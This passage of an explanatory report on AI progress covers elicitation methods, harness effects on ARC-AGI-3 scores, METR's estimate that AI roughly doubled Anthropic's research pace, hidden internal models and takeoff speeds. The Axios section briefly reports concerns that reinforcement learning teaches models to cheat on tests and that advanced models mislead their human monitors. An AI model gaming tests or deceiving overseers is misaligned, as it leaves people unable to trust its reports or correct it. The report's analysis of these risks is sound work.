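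The choice of text is another weakness. A developer that adds more code to its training data will probably get a lower loss on code without an equal gain elsewhere, and nobody outside OpenAI and its partners can inspect this particular code. Pachocki concedes that predicting code is a poor guide to the abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. According to thezvi, the held-out set is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, though thezvi doubts it. A model can also predict a common mistake very well, and Google DeepMind researchers objected, PYMNTS reports, that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

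Changes in tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, can also distort comparisons of loss. OpenAI used one tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and another from GPT-4o onwards, and thezvi notes a concern that the figures may not correct for the change. Suppose one tokenizer splits a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens and a model has an average loss of 0.90 per token, for a total of 225. Another tokenizer splits the file into 225 longer tokens, and an equally good model has an average loss of 1.00 per token. The total is still 225, but the second model looks worse because its loss per token is higher. Dividing the total by the number of bytes instead of tokens removes the difference. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, has suggested a measure of this kind, bits per byte, for comparisons between companies. The change of tokenizer could have hidden some progress between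 2023 and 2025, but it cannot easily explain the bend in February 2026, almost two years after the change.

The loss has a floor because some of OpenAI's code is inherently unpredictable, but nobody knows how high that floor is. If it is 0.3, a fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 removes about 13% of the avoidable error. If it is 0.6, the same fall removes about 38%. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly near the floor, while each small improvement brings a larger gain in intelligence. A flattening curve could therefore mean either that progress has stalled or that abilities are about to change a great deal.

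Pachocki's forecast for a loss of 0.68 to 0.7 is subject to all of these uncertainties. A developer at 0.76 would reach that range in about five to six months at the pace Cotra and Denain found for 2026, or in roughly three years at the earlier pace. The arrival date is the more testable part of the forecast, because Pachocki says he does not know what the new abilities will be, and that it was far from clear beforehand which ones would appear at the earlier levels. Almost any impressive result in that range would seem to confirm the forecast, so developers can use the loss to judge roughly when to look for new abilities but not to decide which ones to test for.

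## Abilities drawn out after training

A capability overhang is easiest to recognise when a better way of using a finished model raises its test scores in one step, without changing its parameters. Some elicitation methods do change the parameters, which makes it much harder to tell whether the model already had the ability.

### Five ways to get more out of a model

The simplest method changes only the prompt. A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, which may not be enough for a long arithmetic problem if it must answer immediately. In step-by-step prompting, the user asks the model to show its working or gives it a few worked examples. The model then writes down intermediate results and uses them in later steps. This needs no training, but *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates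 that it makes an answer up to ten times as expensive.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small, selected set of examples. To make WebGPT, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with a web browser. This took about 0.01% as much compute as the original training and did not raise the cost of running the model.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning changes the parameters too. The developer gives the model problems whose answers a program can check, has it write many attempts, and makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. This can require a large training run, and the resulting model writes much longer reasoning for each answer.

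A harness passes the model's output to a browser or another program, returns the result and controls the model's next input, all without changing the model's parameters. Besides programmers' time, it mainly requires extra use of the model. A 2023 harness called LATS had a model test its code, reflect on failures and try again, which took about 80 times as much computation per programming problem. With LATS, GPT-3.5 did better on a coding benchmark than GPT-4 did with ordinary prompting.

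Users can also pay for more attempts at the same problem. If a model succeeds in 5% of independent attempts, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of 100 attempts is right. The user then needs a way to pick out the right one. A program can often do this for code, and in other cases a second model, called a verifier, can rate the candidates. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues review, a verifier chose among 100 solutions to each mathematics problem. Training the verifier took only 0.05% of the original training compute, but each answer then took about 200 times as much compute to produce.

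### Compute-equivalent gain

These methods improve different benchmarks, so Davidson and colleagues needed a common unit to compare them. They asked how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement:

Compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the compute used to train the model. C′ is the compute a similar model would need to reach the improved score without the new method. Davidson and colleagues took their data from published experiments, which often give only a lower limit on the gain. If a small model with the method beats a large model without it, the gain is at least the large model's training compute divided by the small model's.

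Two of their estimates show how this works. Step-by-step prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM on school mathematics problems more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so the gain was 540/62, or about 9. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train and Toolformer about 1.5 × 10²², so the gain was more than 20. Fine-tuning accounted for only about 0.1% of Toolformer's compute.

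Gundlach and colleagues cite 4.1-fold annual growth in training compute. At that rate, a ninefold gain equals about 1.6 years of growth and a 20-fold gain about 2.1 years, but only on tasks that the method helps. Extra training compute improves almost everything, whereas Toolformer did not become noticeably better at translation even though one of its tools was a translator. Toolformer and GPT-3 also belong to different model families, so some of the difference between them may have nothing to do with tools.

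Davidson and colleagues measured the gain from a post-training technique as the increase in training compute that would improve performance by the same amount. They found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting when they used data from more recent models, but within a model family the method usually helped larger models more. A technique that does little for today's model may therefore be valuable on its successor, and an overhang can grow unnoticed with each new model. This measure is not useful for tasks that a model cannot do at all without a harness, such as running chemistry experiments through laboratory equipment.

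### Reasoning models

The largest gains from methods of this kind came with reasoning models. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) dates OpenAI's first convincing results to a research project in mid-2023, more than a year before it released o1-preview. He describes the method as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought", which closely fits the idea of releasing a capability overhang.

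This description has some support from OpenAI's loss figures, which thezvi reads as showing little improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Benchmark scores rose greatly over the same period. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from about 5% to 25% during 2025. They say the year's gains came largely without larger training runs, and mainly on tasks where answers are easy to verify.

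Matching the 24-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) between GPT-4 and GPT-5 through scaling alone would take roughly 380 times as much training compute. The gain is about one unit on Ho and colleagues' original scale, and their central estimate for the value of extra compute is 0.168, so the multiple is e^(1/0.168). Their lowest estimate gives about 4,000 times, and their highest about 150. The figure covers more than two years of improvements of every kind, including any in pretraining not reflected in OpenAI's loss figures, so it does not measure the effect of reasoning alone.

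The comparison also doesn't hold the model fixed, since GPT-5 is a different model from GPT-4. Two models can have similar losses without having learned the same things. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 could have done with the later reasoning training.

### The plateau predicted for 2026

If reasoning is a one-time addition to pretrained models, its gains should eventually run out. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, built this idea into a model of METR's time horizon:

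Horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base factor stands for the pretrained model and its ordinary post-training, and γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution. Each factor follows an S-curve over time, rising quickly and then levelling off. Because the factors multiply, a new one can keep the total growing almost exponentially after an older one has slowed, but the total levels off once the last factor does.

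Ge and colleagues fitted the model to 15 record-setting systems released up to November 2025. In the fitted model, the base curve reaches its midpoint in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. Each S-curve can at most double after its midpoint, so the forecast time horizon always stays below four times its June 2026 level. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until early July 2026 and then falls below it.

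The evidence for a plateau was weak. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their model on the same data they had fitted it to, and that it has more parameters than METR's straight line. They also used METR's original set of tasks. METR (2026) had just moved to a new set, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 to 89 days. A task set that underrates recent models makes progress appear to level off.

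The first results of 2026 were too noisy to settle the matter. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements using much longer tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

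A doubling time estimated over a longer period could hide a slowdown since July, but other measures were also rising. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 166 on the ECI in September, according to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

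The predicted plateau had therefore not appeared by late 2026. One likely reason is that the base factor started growing again, since thezvi sees pretraining improving from GPT-5.3 onwards. Ge and colleagues had allowed for this by saying that progress would level off without another breakthrough. That condition is reasonable, but it makes the model hard to refute, because its defenders can attribute any continued growth to a breakthrough after the fact.

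Progress has been less impressive on work that a program cannot check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the length of real tasks that agents complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. This is a strong objection to using METR's horizon to measure ordinary work, but it doesn't support the prediction of a plateau, which concerned METR's own measure.

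### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 provides a much cleaner comparison because the model stayed fixed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores on the same hidden set of puzzle games with two harnesses. The headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, appeared on the same day.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost in thousands of dollars, Standard | Cost in thousands of dollars, Provider Adapter |
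|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |

The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and shortens long conversations by compaction, which replaces old material with a summary. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that without these features, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out the game again at every move, and the harness deleted the oldest moves when the record grew too long.

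ARC Prize treats 62.7% as Astra's comparable score because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, while the adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

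The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 98.6% in the other, a gain of about 3.7 in log-odds. Claude Opus 5 and Astra differ by only 1.4 in log-odds on the Standard harness. Changing Astra's harness therefore affected the score more than switching from Claude Opus 5 to Astra, and it made the test cheaper to run.

The adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, when the model should have little private reasoning to preserve. This suggests that better handling of the game's history contributed a great deal to the gain, and that preserving private reasoning may not explain most of it. The published scores do not separate the effects of the two features.

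OpenAI trains its models with retained reasoning and already uses both features in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, so this was hardly an overhang for its customers. The ability was hidden mainly from people who judged the model by its Standard score. Strands Agents claims an even larger effect for Claude Opus 5, which it says scored 99.95% in the company's own harness, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard. That claim needs independent confirmation on the same hidden games.

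### Drawing out an ability or teaching it

When only the harness changes, the first question is whether the new software supplies part of the skill itself, as a built-in maze solver would. Astra's adapter contained no information about the games and only helped the model keep track of what it had seen and worked out. Astra also needed fewer moves than the median tested person on 96% of levels, so it was not winning through extensive trial and error.

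A weaker model scored far lower than Astra in a similar harness. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same two features, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The games and exact software differed from Astra's, but the result suggests that the harness alone could not produce a score near 100%. Astra's case is therefore good evidence that the model already had the ability.

Training methods are harder to judge because they change the parameters. An evaluator could have the model from before the extra training attempt a problem thousands of times. If it occasionally finds a solution by valid reasoning, the training mostly made a rare behaviour common. If it never does, and the later model succeeds most of the time, the training probably taught the model something new.

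Even this test doesn't always give a clear answer. Suppose a solution takes ten unusual steps, and the earlier model has a 10% chance of taking each one. It would complete all ten about once in ten billion attempts. The model could already take each step, but no evaluator would have seen the whole solution. Training that makes the model combine the steps reliably both draws out old abilities and teaches a new one.

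The amount of training is another clue to whether it drew out an existing ability or taught a new one. A few thousand demonstrations cannot contain much of what WebGPT needed to know about the world, so its fine-tuning mainly taught it to use a browser and apply what it already knew. A simple reward is a less reliable sign that the ability already existed. AlphaGo Zero learned only from wins and losses, so reinforcement learning can teach new abilities given enough attempts.

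The abilities of reasoning models probably come from both drawing out existing ability and new learning. PaLM reasoned better when shown worked examples, so part of the ability existed before developers trained for it. But OpenAI and Anthropic have since expanded reinforcement learning towards the limits of their computing infrastructure, and gains that require that much training look more like new learning. OpenAI could estimate how much each contributes by repeatedly testing its old pretrained models on problems that the newer ones solve.

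A new prompt or harness can spread an ability suddenly because it can work on every copy of a model within a day, whereas an ability that needs a large training run reaches users only after someone has paid for the run and released the result.

### What a test at release can bound

A model that succeeds at a task during testing has the ability, but a failure shows only that the model did not succeed with the prompts, harness and number of attempts that the testers used. If a model fails 300 independent attempts, its true success rate is probably below 1%. But at a rate of exactly 1%, someone who makes another 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. A better harness could also raise the rate.

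Testers can get a more useful bound by trying to draw out as much ability as possible. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters anyone can download, OpenAI imitated an attacker by fine-tuning it for dangerous biological, chemical and cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even this version did not reach the company's "High" capability level. The test gives a reasonable estimate of what a skilled attacker could achieve with the methods of the time, but not with methods invented later.

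Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend leaving a safety buffer by introducing protective measures before a model reaches a capability level known to be hazardous. The methods they surveyed suggest that this buffer should allow for gains on some tasks equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of at least 5 to 20. The progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was equivalent to a factor of several hundred, though much of it may have required new training that a user of GPT-4 could not have carried out. A developer can repeat its tests whenever a better method appears, but it cannot recall downloaded copies of a model like gpt-oss-120b.

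## AI research sped up by AI, and models kept inside the laboratories

Better algorithms and elicitation methods come from research, and AI systems now do part of that research. If a model helps its developer build a better model, which then helps even more, progress can speed up even without a capability overhang. Whether this happens depends on how quickly AI gets better at research and how quickly the remaining improvements become harder to find.

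### When the loop speeds up

The simplest model of this loop assumes that AI does all the research on a fixed set of computers. Software quality here means the amount of useful research the AI can do on them in a day. Suppose that each doubling of the total research done so far yields r doublings of software quality. Then:

Time for the next doubling / time for the last doubling = 2^(1/r − 1)

Improvements get harder to find, so each doubling of quality needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But by then the AI also works twice as fast, so the same amount of research takes half as long. With r = 2, the next doubling needs about 1.41 times as much research but takes only about 0.71 times as long.

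The table shows how long each doubling takes, in months, if the first one takes a year.

| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 16.2 | 21.7 | 29.3 | 39.4 |

Five doublings take less than three years if r is 2 and almost ten years if r is 0.7. In the slow case, progress keeps slowing even though AI does all the research, so full automation is not enough to cause acceleration. In the fast case, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within the first 41 months, which is impossible, so some limit outside the model would have to slow progress before then.

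Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss an economic model of this loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which METR released in July 2026. Recursive self-improvement usually means AI building better successors to itself. They consider whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

### Experiments, data and people

AI researchers need computers for experiments as well as for thinking. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, cites a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

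Research speed = (labour speed)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

If AI doubles labour speed (how fast the researchers work) while the computers stay the same, research as a whole becomes only 1.46 times as fast.

In the feedback model, this rule changes the exponent to 1/r − 0.55. Progress on fixed hardware then accelerates only if r is above about 1.8. Even with r = 2, progress barely accelerates, with each doubling taking 0.97 times as long as the last. New hardware, however, would speed research up. Kwa says compute is tripling every year, which by the same rule would make research about 1.6 times as fast each year even if AI did not improve.

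The simple model also leaves out data. An AI can generate and check its own practice problems in much of mathematics and programming, but in other fields it may have to wait for results from the physical world.

When AI speeds up only some steps of a research project, the remaining human work limits how fast the project can go. Suppose a project takes five days of coding and five days of decisions and discussion. Making the coding ten times faster cuts the total from 10 days to 5.5, and even instant coding would only double the speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a limit of this kind. It reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is still much worse at choosing which goals to pursue.

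### From faster coding to faster research

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic warns that this is almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity. Kwa tried to work out what it implies for research. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI does not help with the other half:

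Gain in labour speed = 8^0.5 = about 2.8

This estimate barely depends on whether extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If it cannot, researchers will shift hours from coding to other work, so the eightfold increase in output must mean that each hour of coding has become far more productive.

By Greenblatt's rule, a 2.8-fold gain in labour speed makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the speed of research requires a gain of about 3.5-fold. But AI may use more lines of code to do the same job. An earlier METR experiment suggests about 1.8 times as many, though this figure is very uncertain. When Kwa corrected for this and assumed that AI helps less with the most important code, the gain in labour speed fell to between 1.8 and 2.1, which would make research only 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. His central estimate is 2.5 for labour, or about 1.7 for research, and he notes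 that others at METR disagree with him.

Anthropic's employees gave a higher figure in a March 2026 survey, with a median estimate that AI had raised their output fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, taken literally, this would make AI as useful as letting every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passed, including in meetings and while thinking. It considers this very unlikely.

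### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on AI speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and released its findings on 5 November. It examined internal benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and conducted about fifteen interviews.

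According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

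The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been greater than its scores showed, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

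METR's broader judgement also draws on interviews and confidential data. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Some members disagreed. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR cautioned that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that software or a language model can grade.

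### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, but that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. If AI caused 80% of the doubling in pace, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. This is close to Kwa's result from lines of code, but both figures are too uncertain for the match to mean much.

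Most of the help came from AI working as an assistant. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now they try far more of them. AI could not yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. By Greenblatt's rule, even a true twelvefold gain in labour speed would make research only about 3.9 times as fast.

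A reader of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that the slowest stage of the work limits the pace of the whole company, so many people can work four times as fast without the company moving much faster. The reader also suspected that people overestimate the benefit of a new model when they have just started using it.

METR saw no evidence that a shortage of compute, data or new algorithmic ideas would block further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the possible limits had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

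### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any confidential information from the public version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders would need this kind of information to estimate r, so they cannot use the public version to judge whether the feedback is strong enough to keep accelerating progress.

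ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports a reply by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions and accepts that the redactions make them harder to check, but argues that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement for the most important part of the assessment.

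### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic had given lower estimates for most of the year. In April, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the effect of AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. In August, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

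The private version of the August report was less definite. Brinsa says its central estimate was an acceleration factor just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but still called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a factor of at least 1.5, according to thezvi.

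These figures are closer to METR's than they look, because they don't all measure the same thing. Anthropic's August statement compares research with AI's help to research without it, while METR compares recent progress with progress in an earlier period. METR's comparison includes gains from hiring and other causes, but leaves out whatever help AI was already giving in 2024 and 2025. A true factor of 1.8 on one measure could easily be 2 on the other.

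A threshold of exactly two is hard to apply when the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July.

### Progress that outsiders cannot see

METR's estimate depends partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. The company finished training three of them, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes data from newer, unreleased models.

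The unreleased models also make the change look more likely to last. The public models alone could fit a single step up at Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests such a step could have occurred because Mythos may belong to a new and larger class of model. If Anthropic had used unusually large amounts of compute for it, later models might return to a slower pace. METR has ruled out faster compute growth as the cause of the change.

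Steady progress inside a company can look sudden from outside. Suppose a company's models improve by 15 index points a year and it releases one every two months, so each release gains 2.5 points. It then releases nothing for eight months. The next model will be 10 points better than the last one the public saw, although progress inside the company never sped up. The jump is zero by AI Impacts' formula, because the new score is exactly on the old trend. But customers, attackers and outside evaluators still get four releases' worth of new abilities in one day.

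If the company's internal pace doubles during those eight months, the new model will be 20 points better. That puts it 10 points above the old trend, or eight months ahead of it. Someone who sees only the releases cannot tell whether the extra progress came steadily or in one step just before the release.

A simple formula gives the size of the gap:

Gap in ability = pace of internal progress × delay before release

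Faster research widens the gap between a company's internal models and the public's, even if the release delay stays the same. With a six-month delay, the public is 7.5 points behind if models improve by 15 points a year, and 15 points behind if they improve by 30. Companies can also run their own models with far more compute than ordinary customers can afford. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, gives a rough estimate of 10,000 times as much.

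Outside evaluators can sometimes examine internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Anthropic finished training Models 2, 3 and 4 after that exercise ended. When METR later worked at Anthropic, it used the company's records of those models and did not ask to test them itself.

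### The Axios report and the Riemann claim

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI consider some unreleased models too powerful to release safely. The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, according to Yeni Safak. The sources said the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to continue training new ones. Some worried that reinforcement learning teaches models to cheat on tests, and that the most advanced models give their human monitors misleading explanations.

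Outsiders cannot tell how common these views are, because people who talk to journalists may be more worried than their colleagues. In response, Anthropic said it might slow or hold back releases even if that hurt the company, and OpenAI said new safety requirements could delay its releases. Longer delays would widen the gap between internal and public models.

Anthropic's spokesperson added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. It also doesn't stop the feedback loop, because the company can still use the model for research. The public may see no progress while work on the model's successor speeds up.

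Axios also reported that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The report matches Zvi Mowshowitz's earlier account but does not independently confirm the proof. If the proof is correct, outsiders learned of a major advance in AI's mathematical ability from an announcement, before they could test the model themselves.

### Fast and gradual takeoff

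Researchers use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would last months or less, and a gradual one would last years or decades. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict a fast takeoff, in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

After METR's assessment, thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quoted Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

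*METR Time Horizons* predicted in early 2026 that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. Growth in time horizons had not slowed by November 2026, but the forecast could still be right about 2027.

METR's findings are evidence against the view that AI has little effect on the speed of AI research. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. But at twice the old pace, ten years of progress would still take five, which is far from a fast takeoff. Fitting ten years into one would require research to go ten times as fast, and by Greenblatt's rule, AI would have to speed up labour about 66-fold to achieve that if compute stayed the same.

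That may be within reach for a company that can run hundreds of thousands of copies of a model. But multiplying the number of copies helps less than multiplying their speed by the same factor, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. The rule is also a guess about how today's research works, and nobody has tested it at such extremes. People who expect a fast takeoff therefore need to show that AI can make much better use of each experiment or do without most of them.

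A lasting acceleration also requires that AI's contribution keep growing. Suppose total research effort has been doubling every year and AI then doubles the speed of research once. Progress is at first twice as fast as before, but only 1.5 times as fast after seven months and 1.33 times after a year, because each further gain takes more research than the last. If Anthropic's models did improve 1.9 times as fast for a whole year, a single boost from AI probably cannot explain it. METR's view that AI's contribution grew over the year fits better.

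None of this proves that the loop can sustain itself. People still choose the goals and make the most important contributions, and companies keep adding compute from outside the loop by buying more chips. A test would have to separate the gains due to AI's research from those due to extra compute and staff, then check whether AI's contribution is growing fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new improvements.

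Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, consider the speed-up of AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in capability. They recommend that companies track it in a standard way, and suggest that planners revise any forecast of slower progress if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. They also warn that annual assessments would be too infrequent if progress becomes very fast. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's analysis of its pace, but one report from one company cannot replace regular measurements that outsiders can compare.

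## How a new system makes earlier ones obsolete

People call an AI system obsolete for three reasons. A newer system may have beaten its record on some measure. Another system may do the same work for less money. Or newer systems may be able to do jobs that it can't, so testing it no longer shows what AI can do. These changes can happen many months apart, and their order varies.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. That October, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest model in its series, which scores 127.6 in a table from Epoch AI, compared with 126.0 for GPT-4. Small models are usually cheap to run, so by then GPT-4 was probably poor value for most work. In December, OpenAI's o1 scored about 17 points more than GPT-4, and anyone who still judged AI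 by GPT-4's attempts at hard problems would have badly underestimated what it could do.

Whether an older system is still worth its price depends on how much its failures cost. Suppose the old system costs $1 per task and succeeds 60% of the time, while a new one costs $5 and succeeds 90% of the time. If a person can fix each failure for $5, the old system costs $3 per task on average and the new one $5.50. If each failure costs $50, the old system averages $21 and the new one $10. The new system is cheaper only when a failure costs more than about $13.

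### Steady progress and the Elo formula

A system can improve at a constant pace for decades and still overtake a particular rival within a few years. Chess shows this clearly because the Elo formula turns a difference in ratings into an expected score, with a draw counting as half a win:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. Ho and colleagues use the same kind of curve for benchmarks. The table shows a player who gains 50 points a year on an opponent whose rating stays the same.

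| Rating difference | Expected score | Years since the first row |
|---|---|---|
| −382 | 10% | 0 |
| −191 | 25% | 3.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 7.6 |
| +191 | 75% | 11.5 |
| +382 | 90% | 15.3 |

Moving from a 10% score to a 90% score takes about 764 rating points, or about 15 years at this pace. Customers can switch much more abruptly. Someone who wants the strongest program for analysing games has no reason to buy the second strongest, even if it would score 45% against the strongest. That score corresponds to a lead of 35 points, which is less than a year's progress.

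A popular account of how quickly computers overtook grandmasters at chess is inconsistent. It says that engines improved by 50 Elo points a year for 40 years, and that a grandmaster who expected to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would have lost 90% of them ten years later. But ten years at 50 points a year is only 500 points, which would raise the computer's expected score from 10% to 66%, not 90%.

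Real ratings also put the change earlier. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from a Swedish association that tested programs by playing them against one another. The top program was rated 2,607 at the end of 2000 and 3,227 at the end of 2010, a gain of 620 points. A player rated 2,500, roughly the minimum for a grandmaster, would have had an expected score of 89% against the top program in 1990, 35% in 2000 and 9% in 2006. The change from 89% to 9% took 16 years, close to the formula's 15.

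The popular account is more accurate for a player as strong as Garry Kasparov. At his rating of about 2,850, a player's expected score against the programs would have fallen from 80% in 2000 to 10% in 2010. All these figures are approximate because the programs' ratings come mainly from games against other programs.

The largest jump that AI Impacts found in these ratings came in 2008 and equaled four years of progress, and part of it came from faster test computers. Human players therefore lost their lead without a large break in the trend.

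### Crashing waves and rising tides

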